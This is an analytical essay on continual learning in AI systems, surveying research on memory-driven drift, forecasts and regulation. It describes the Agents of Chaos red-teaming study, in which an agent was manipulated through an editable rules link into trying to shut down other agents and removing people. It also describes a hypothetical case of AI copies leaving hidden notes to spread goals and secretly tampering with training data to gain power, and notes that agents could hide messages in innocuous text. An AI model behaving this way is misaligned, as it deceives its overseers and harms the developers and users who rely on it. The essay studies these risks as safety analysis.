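A system's abilities and refusals can change while its goals stay roughly the same. Changes in its goals would be more serious, and the work itself could cause them. Developers choose the training tasks and can remove those that reward dishonesty. A system that learns on the job trains on whatever its employer gives it, and some jobs have bad incentives. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and sales staff often get better at manipulating customers. The essay also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

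Learning one bad habit might also change a model's behaviour in other situations. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) describes a harmless case in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. The paper also cites work on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in much broader ways.

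The weakest step in the argument is from a bad habit at work to a bad goal in general. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits, for example, was only a way of earning its reward as a coding agent. Emergent misalignment shows that broader changes can happen, but the researchers who found it deliberately trained their models on bad behaviour, while most jobs reward mostly good work. A developer could also include some training in good character in every update.

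Even if each update is checked, the risk of a serious fault can add up over many updates. Suppose a system gets one update a day for 180 days, each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, and the check catches 95% of faults. The chance that at least one serious fault gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)¹⁸⁰, or about 16%. A related worry, from a Redwood Research post written with Westover and Khandelwal, is that a system modified enough times may become misaligned even if every modification is chosen for scoring well on alignment tests. If the tests are unreliable and never change, the faults that survive are the ones the tests can't detect.

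### Reflection that the system stores

Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) made the earlier and more general argument that new beliefs can change how someone acts on values they already have. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without adopting a new value. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. If it stores that conclusion, it will apply the same three values very differently from then on.

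Herd thinks it would be hard to block this kind of learning without also blocking useful learning. An agent uses the same ability to remember where to file reports and to remember a new view about who counts as a person. He also thinks an agent that kept reflecting on its values might make them more consistent, which could improve or damage its alignment. He calls this process value crystallization.

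*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* develops this into a second way an agent's goals could change. It compares the agent to a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions, looks for a principle that explains them and ends up a utilitarian. The principle may lead to concern for animals, but an extreme version could justify killing everyone to end suffering. An agent might begin this kind of reasoning because two of its goals conflict, because it meets a situation its instructions don't cover, or because its developer asks it to reflect. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful thought. If the agent has persistent memory, it can build on its conclusions in later sessions.

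The doubtful step in the essay's argument is from reflecting on methods to reflecting on basic goals. An agent can ask whether a subtask is worth doing without asking whether it should obey its developer at all. The essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree with it on this point. Storing a conclusion also doesn't ensure that the agent will act on it. Agents in Continual Learning Bench often failed to use notes directly relevant to their work.

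There was little evidence when Herd wrote. He mentions chats in which a model calling itself Nova claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but he hadn't looked into these reports closely. He also thought agents weren't yet competent enough to direct their own memory. That view is now out of date, since agents such as Claude Code decide for themselves what to write down.

### Values that spread through shared memory

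A rare goal could become common if copies of a system learn from one another. Alex Mallen describes this risk in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). In his example, an AI occasionally notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but now and then it leaves a note in a memory that people can't read, urging later copies to improve AI welfare. If enough copies adopt this goal, they might eventually try to gain power over the developer, perhaps by secretly tampering with the data for the next model.

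Mallen's main argument is that shared memory would tend to favour the spread of values aimed at lasting influence, many of which he thinks are dangerous. A copy with a long-term goal has a reason to influence later copies, because giving them the same goal helps achieve it, whereas a copy whose only goal is to finish today's task has no such reason.

Whether an unwanted goal spreads depends on how many copies pick it up from each copy that has it. Suppose 10,000 copies work each day, reading notes from the day before, and one of them has the goal. If each copy with the goal passes it on to two copies the next day, most copies could have it in about two weeks. If each passes it on to an average of 0.9 copies, it will probably die out. A test before release could easily miss the goal in either case, because only one copy in 10,000 would show it and the memory would still be empty.

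The argument's weakest assumption is that reading a note can give a copy a new goal strong enough for the copy to pass on. Mallen calls the risk speculative and says there were no clear examples. People have since described AI "personas" that persuade users to post prompts that recreate the personas in other chats, but those spread only with human help. The agents in the July attack shared methods and plans more directly, through their message board, but this doesn't show that they acquired lasting values from one another.

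Readable memory has one disadvantage for safety. If everything an agent has learned is in text files, the agent can copy its personality to another system without stealing any weights.

### Two weeks with agents that remember

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes the most detailed study of agents with persistent memory. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that ran around the clock with their own storage, email and access to a chat server. Four of the six named agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They ran on OpenClaw, a scaffold that keeps an agent's long-term memory, daily logs and operating instructions in text files, all of which the agents could edit.

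In one case, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to help write rules for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the rules in its memory, but the researcher could edit them and later added harmful instructions. Ash refused about half the time at first. After the researcher reworded the instructions, it eventually complied in every case. It tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. The weights stayed the same throughout, and anyone who inspected Ash's memory would have seen only a link.

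Other failures came from too little memory. When someone on the server changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed and refused to obey. The impostor then opened a private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions, and got Ash to delete its own memory files. In another case, an agent, Doug, warned a second agent, Mira, about a researcher's suspicious requests. Mira said it had learned from the warning, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of this in Mira's memory files.

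Deleting information from Ash's files also did not fully remove it. When a researcher pressed Ash to erase people's names, it deleted them from its files, but they were still in the context of its current session. Ash soon revealed that it knew one of them.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and didn't estimate how often failures happen. They gave outsiders direct access to agents that, according to OpenClaw's security advice, are unsuitable for shared use, and people started most of the agents' actions. The study provides strong evidence that persistent memory gives outsiders a way to influence agents' later behaviour, but little evidence that agents develop new goals by themselves.

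### When nobody is attacking

Memory can also cause harm in ordinary use. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI office assistant at a medical practice that stores one patient's diabetes treatment and, months later, includes those details in a reply to another patient with diabetes. Each step looks reasonable, and the mistake is possible only because the assistant's memory has grown.

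Measuring this is harder than counting mistakes over time. When the researchers ran an agent through 1,867 emails from an employee of Enron, violations piled up as the company approached collapse. But they also piled up for an agent with no memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory after different numbers of interactions and gave each copy the same test questions. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from something the agent had retrieved. For a memory built from ℓ interactions, the rate is

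q(ℓ) = violations caused by memory / number of test questions.

This rate tended to rise with ℓ across eight kinds of memory, and also in OpenClaw-style agents that keep plain text files. Reordering the interactions made little difference, which suggests that the amount and content of memory matter more than the sequence. The highest rates came from questions selected because they had already caused problems, so they don't show how often real users would encounter the problem. The measure also doesn't subtract cases where memory made a reply safer.

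Some small errors had large consequences. One agent combined two severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a general range for European staff, then told a third employee to expect £20,000. A monitor that checked what the agent had retrieved caught at least 97% of violations before the agent replied. That figure doesn't measure false alarms, which a useful monitor must also limit.

Stored preferences can also affect an agent's actions where they aren't relevant. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, using memories of traits such as impatience or concern about cost. For example, an agent that remembers its user likes to save money might order fewer safety checks than a job needs. In 105 scenarios designed to provoke such errors, these memories made 38–83% of the agents' settings worse, depending on the model, compared with 5–12% for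 neutral memories. All eight models were affected, and neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites experiments in which an agent picked up harmful content from material it read, kept it in memory, and was influenced by it only in a later session. A test that covers a single session could miss this.

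*Agent Drift* (2026) emphasises that behaviour can change in these ways even when the weights do not. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes drift in an agent's beliefs, habits and goals. The experiments above mostly concern beliefs and habits, so the evidence is thinnest for drift in goals, which worries Herd and Mallen most.

Gradual drift is hard to notice because no single step looks unusual. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but gives that number only as a rough guide. A slight bias in an agent's work can change its behaviour more than a lot of random variation. If each of 1,000 interactions moves an agent one unit forward or back at random, it typically ends up about 32 units from where it started (√1,000 ≈ 32). If 55%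 of the interactions push the same way, it ends up about 100 units away.

### Testing where a system might go

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study how a system changes as it learns, as well as its state at release. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories with different users, tasks and attackers. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning and test each copy's abilities and behaviour. The results would show which changes are likely, and evaluators could use them to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change.

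The simulations would be expensive. Testing 1,000 simulated six-month histories once a month would mean running the full set of tests 6,000 times. Even if every copy stayed safe, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule used earlier, or 3,000 users in a million. The real figure could be higher, because simulated users may not behave like real ones.

There may also be a limit to how far ahead a learning system's behaviour can be predicted, as there is with the weather. Suppose two copies of a system differ by 0.001 on some measure of behaviour, and the gap doubles every week. After ten weeks the gap is about 1. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about three weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that a learning system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which it reaches only after a rare series of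 events, so even a thousand safe histories can't prove that no harmful pattern exists. Nobody yet knows how serious these problems are for real systems, so they want to begin with today's agents with memory. They also suggest designing systems that stop learning, or return to an earlier state, when the monitor can no longer predict them.

Other remedies have costs of their own:

- **Repeated audits** would catch some changes after release, but Mallen notes that the audit team may already be busy with the next model.
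- **Limits on drift** would trigger a new evaluation once a model had moved too far from its tested state. Someone would first have to find a measure of distance that tracks danger, and Astra's edit suggests that counting changed weights won't do.
- **Checks on the model's internals** could show whether the parts that produce refusals still work. Barez thinks watching 50 such parts might be cheaper than trying endless prompts, but reliable tools for following them through training don't exist yet.
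- **Regular resets or separate memories** would stop a bad idea from spreading, at the cost of useful lessons.

Keeping memory in text is the most practical of the proposals, because people can read, correct or delete a note, and many agents already work this way. It may put a developer at a disadvantage if opaque memory works better. An agent could also hide a message in innocent-looking text, and Ash's link shows that a readable note can point to something that changes later. A large organisation would also have too many notes for people to read, so another model would have to read most of them.

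Learning after release could also make systems safer. Readable memories would let overseers see what an agent believes as well as what it does. If an agent behaved badly in a new situation, its developer could correct it quickly and permanently, without adding another instruction to its prompt. An honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better than one whose earlier reasoning had been deleted. However, methods that teach a system new skills may not work as well for teaching it better values, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* leaves that question open.

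### What the law says about systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act defines AI systems to include those that adapt after deployment. If the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, describes planned changes when the system is first assessed, Article 43 doesn't require a new assessment for those changes. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. Since 2022, American regulators have also been able to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself.

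This works best for narrow systems. The maker of a scanner can specify that the software will adjust to a hospital's equipment and keep its error rate below a certain level, while the developer of a general assistant can't list everything it might learn from a million users.

The rules for the most powerful general models depend partly on how much computation went into training. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that such thresholds will become less reliable if models gain abilities through use. For example, a personal copy of a model with 100 billion parameters might train on 100,000 tokens a day. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the copy would use 6 × 10¹⁶ operations a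 day. It would need more than 400,000 years to add 10²⁵ operations, but it could learn something dangerous much sooner.

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, also sees a problem with liability. In his example, a developer makes a model that doesn't discriminate by race, another company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent who caused the change probably had no means of detecting it, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns. Audits before release and rules that focus on the developer's conduct at that stage would miss the harm. Regulators could require continuous monitoring of each user's copy, but that would also mean monitoring what people do with it.

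## Whether the risk would jump or rise gradually

The fourth premise of the argument from frozen weights is that deployed systems will continue to lack durable learning. If that is wrong, the speed of the change matters a great deal. If the limit weakened over ten years, developers and regulators could respond step by step, but a single release that removed it could turn the agents people already rely on into fast learners within weeks.

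### The case for a jump

Samuel Knoche argues in the January 2026 essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that a sudden change is a real possibility. An overhang is ability held back by one obstacle, so removing the obstacle releases a lot at once. Knoche notes that language models already have two kinds of superhuman memory. Their weights contain more facts than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and their context windows hold hundreds of pages word for word. But nothing carries what a model learns in its context window into its weights.

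The case for a jump needs four things to be true:

1. Companies have already deployed very capable models widely.
2. Durable learning is the main thing these models lack.
3. One method could supply it to all of them.
4. Copies could pool what they learn.

Knoche thinks solving continual learning could produce "a step change in general capability" if it is a key bottleneck, and compares the possible effect to that of reinforcement learning. The time horizon METR measures for AI models doubled about every seven months over six years, but about every four to five months from 2024, and many people credit reinforcement learning for the difference. A model that remembered its work could bring a similar improvement, since it could work for weeks without repeatedly compressing its context.

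His comparison supports a more gradual change than a sudden jump. Over two years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold, and one that doubles every four and a half months grows about 40-fold. The difference is large, but it builds up over many releases, and people can watch it happen.

Patel (2025) wrote that if AI systems learned in every job at once and merged what they learned, they could produce "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He thought such a system might in effect become a superintelligence quite quickly, even if researchers made no further progress on algorithms.

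The computing power for this may already exist. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI companies to start training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, or about 3,300 lifetimes each. If a model could learn as much from each operation as a person does, it would quickly become vastly superhuman. Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it learned that efficiently. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1* estimated that one lifetime's computation costs roughly $200,000 and would fall to about $30,000 within five years, which would let many groups experiment at that scale.

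### Why the change could be gradual

Patel doesn't expect the explosion to happen suddenly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compares continual learning to in-context learning. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be very powerful, but developers have kept improving it since. He expected the labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

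This is an objection to the third premise, because the first method that developers could add to every model would probably be weak. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google's Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. He thinks a system that learned like a person would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, figure out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting older memories. A method could reduce forgetting without meeting the other two requirements. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that his work was enough.

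Existing models may also need different training before they can use a new method well. A commenter on Knoche's essay points out that the long texts in training data are mostly books and documents. These rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and doing better, so the data gives a model few examples of learning over time.

Even a good method would spread unevenly because of the cost of serving private weights. Knoche acknowledges this and expects providers to start with updates that they compute once and share among many customers. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten add that each firm would need its own version of the model and would have to start over whenever the developer released a better one. But Knoche notes that companies already pay more than $200,000 a year for a senior engineer, so some could afford a model that knew their business thoroughly. Cost would therefore delay ordinary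 uses more than the most valuable ones, such as AI research inside the labs.

The second premise, that durable learning is the main missing part, is also open to doubt. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists continual learning as one of six problems, alongside hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If it's right, solving continual learning alone would leave models well short of AGI. The risk could still jump later, because if all six are necessary, solving the last one could let progress on the other five take full effect at once.

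Another reason to doubt the second premise is that partial forms of learning are already in use, so some of the gain has already happened. In February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball described how Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his earlier projects before starting a new one and would recall, for example, that a dataset had needed an extra preparation step two months earlier. He struggled to see why this wasn't a kind of learning on the job.

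Companies also sell repeated retraining. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees and a $300 million valuation, lets customers collect feedback on an open model's work and automatically retrains the model on that feedback. The legal AI company Harvey uses it to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts. These services make a sudden change less likely, because a better method would replace something that already partly works. They help less with knowledge that is both local and hard to write down, so a new method could still make a sudden difference there.

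Patel expects each additional copy to add less to the pooled experience, because many copies will learn the same lessons. A reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site accepts this for consulting but not for AI research, where even the billionth copy might find something important that the others missed. Patel also expects rivals to copy any breakthrough quickly, since using the new feature would show them how it worked. Earlier advantages that companies expected to compound, such as having more users, have done little to reduce competition.

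Quick copying would make it harder for one company to get far ahead. But it wouldn't slow the technology itself, and it would give more people access to AI systems that can learn.

### Limits from computation and feedback

Greenblatt notes that learning efficiently from few examples might take a lot of computation, which would slow Patel's explosion. His estimate of a brain's lifetime computation, spread over 30 years, comes to roughly 10²² operations a year. A million agents that used as much computation as brains would need about 10²⁸ operations a year, as much as ten of the large training runs he had in mind.

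At $200,000 per lifetime, each agent would cost about $6,700 a year, far less than an employee. An agent that needed 30 times as much computation as a brain would cost about as much as Knoche's engineer. The cost of computation could keep agents that learn out of most jobs for years, but only if the learning method is much less efficient than the brain. That limit would weaken gradually as computation prices fell.

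Feedback may be harder to speed up, because more chips won't shorten the wait to see whether a business strategy worked. Learning would therefore probably improve fastest in programming, mathematics and breaking into computer systems, and more slowly in the abilities needed for a long political campaign.

### Two curves

How quickly ability grows also depends on whether learning improves only an agent's work or the learning method as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's ability starts at 100 and learning adds 5 points in the first month. If it adds the same amount every month, ability after n months is

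Aₙ = 100 + 5n.

If each gain also improves the learning method, so that the monthly gain grows in proportion to ability, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + 5 × (Aₙ/100),

which gives Aₙ = 100 × 1.05ⁿ.

| Months | Fixed gain | Gain that improves learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 |
| 6 | 130 | 134 |
| 12 | 160 | 180 |
| 24 | 220 | 323 |
| 36 | 280 | 579 |

An agent learning a shop's payment system is closer to the first case, because knowing how refunds work doesn't make it a better learner. An agent that designs training methods is closer to the second. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. If a test of ability could be off by 10%, it couldn't reliably distinguish them until the eleventh month.

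Pooling makes the first curve steeper but leaves it a straight line. If many copies together learned ten times as much, ability would rise by 50 points a month and reach 700 after a year, more than the second curve reaches in three years. This is close to Patel's explosion, which needs no improvement in the learning method. The rise would slow down when the copies ran out of new things to learn.

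Kokotajlo's forecast relies on the second curve. He expects AI to speed up AI research, which would produce better learning methods much sooner than people could alone. Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on without success for most of a century. His doubt is reasonable, but human researchers could supply the ideas while agents ran far more experiments.

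The second curve also assumes that further improvements don't get harder to find. If the difficulty rose in proportion to ability, it would cancel the benefit of the better method, and the second curve would become the first. If the monthly gain instead grew with the square of ability, the continuous version of the formula would reach infinity after 20 months, though a shortage of chips or some other limit would stop the growth before then. Nobody has measured which assumption is most accurate for continual learning.

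Smooth progress in learning can also have sudden effects. The Dwarkesh Podcast commenter who disagreed with Patel about AI research also argues that automating all of it would be far more valuable than automating 90–99% of it. Suppose agents do their share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 10 times as fast when agents do 90% of it, 100 times as fast at 99%, and 1,000 times as fast at 99.9%. The last few percentage points could include the judgement that people develop through experience. A modest improvement in learning could then greatly speed up research, at least until computing power or the time experiments take became the limit.

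### Dated predictions, checked in December 2026

Two people at Anthropic made the best-known optimistic predictions. Dario Amodei said in mid-2025 that there was some evidence continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". *Perspectives on continual learning*, a 2026 survey, dates the remark to July, and Transformer dates it to August. In December 2025, the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would probably get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

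| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, mid-2025 | Less difficult than it seems | Too vague to settle |
| Patel, June 2025 | 50% chance by 2032 that AI learns on the job as well as a person | Open |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | 50% chance of the same by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade to fix this and other weaknesses | Open |
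| Patel, December 2025 | Labs release something they call continual learning in 2026 | Partly right, since startups sell services under that name |
| Douglas, December 2025 | A satisfying solution in 2026 | Not borne out for lasting changes to weights |
| Mowshowitz, February 2026 | Skills and context prove good enough, and this becomes clear within the year | Plausible for coding, unclear elsewhere |

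Douglas didn't define "satisfying", and the year had a few weeks left. But Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), published on 2 December, still describes the reasoning models that firms use as unable to learn continuously from the firms' own knowledge and as needing repeated guidance from staff, like new employees. The article profiles a company that sells a remedy and so has a reason to stress the problem.

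Research from the previous month doesn't show a solution either. The Rio Times reports that the 27-billion-parameter model's best edit to its own weights raised its accuracy on mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points. In the set of eight sessions that included this edit, the model withdrew its changes five times. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves.

Douglas has a better case if notes and context count as learning. By September, GPT-6 Astra could learn almost all the ARC-AGI-3 games within a session, and coding agents routinely reread their own notes. Mark Girolami, a co-founder of Devotion, also thinks the remaining problem is mainly how companies design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily a fundamental limit of the models. His company's approach is a separate model that learns how an organisation works and improves prompts before they reach the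 main model. However, agents in Continual Learning Bench still failed to use relevant notes, so "solved" is too strong even by this standard.

A small prediction market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, set clearer conditions. The breakthrough had to be conceptual, work for general language models and amount to more than a paper with a good result. An undated copy of the page shows a 40% chance. Astra's progress might count as conceptual if it came from a new idea, but better training and preserved context could also explain it.

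The forecast *AI 2027* describes a more gradual path. In it, developers add new training runs weekly at first, and by early 2027 they update the leading model daily. Cursor was retraining its Composer model more than once a day by March 2026, but the gains were modest, so frequent updates alone don't show that a system learns as well as the one in the forecast.

The sceptics' forecasts have therefore held up so far, though most of them concern years still to come. Karpathy also said the field might be only three to five major papers away from solving the problem, so even his estimate of a decade doesn't imply that the limit is permanent. In the survey of safety researchers, five of the seven who answered thought widespread continual learners were less than 50% likely within three years. Four of six thought the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would more likely than not be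 a continual learner. The sample is tiny, and the answers to each forecasting question differed by as much as 70 percentage points.

### How much safety a missing method provides

The main point of Scott Alexander's essay for Astral Codex Ten is that needing a new method makes AI safer only until someone finds that method. He applies a Lindy rule to the nine years since the transformer and gets a 10% chance of an equally important advance within one year, 36% within five and 53% within ten. Someone who accepts these figures could reasonably feel fairly safe about the next year but not about the next decade.

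The estimate depends heavily on the starting point, though. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since about 1989, and applying the same rule to those 37 years gives only a 7.5% chance of a solution within three years and a 25% chance within about twelve. Alexander would reply that this long history is a poor guide because far more people now work on AI and AI itself may soon help them. That seems right, but it means the estimate depends more on judgements about current research than on the rule.

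In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that there is still an architecture to be found that would improve on transformers as much as they improved on the networks before them.

One commenter on Alexander's essay objects that early continual learners might not be useful at all. An assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in five or ten, which no employer would accept. But a developer could collect 1,000 demonstrations from 1,000 copies in an afternoon and share the lesson with all of them. Learning that is too slow for a personal assistant could therefore still be fast enough for a population of copies doing similar work.

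Commenters also point out that the labs have little reason to switch while scaling still works, and Alexander agrees. Models may therefore lack continual learning for years while they become more capable in other ways. If someone then found a good method, they could add it to models much stronger than today's, which would make the overhang larger.

Patel expects plenty of warning, because labs compete to release new features early and the first versions will be visibly flawed. That warning depends on the labs releasing those versions. A respondent to the survey suggested that agents inside AI companies might already share a lot of what they learn through code and skill files, which outsiders can't see. Another respondent thought that continual learning would speed up public adoption of AI, making a pause politically harder just as the warning arrived. A commenter on Knoche's essay observes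 that nobody knows how good continual learning would have to be before current safety assumptions failed, so even a visible early version might not show how much time was left.
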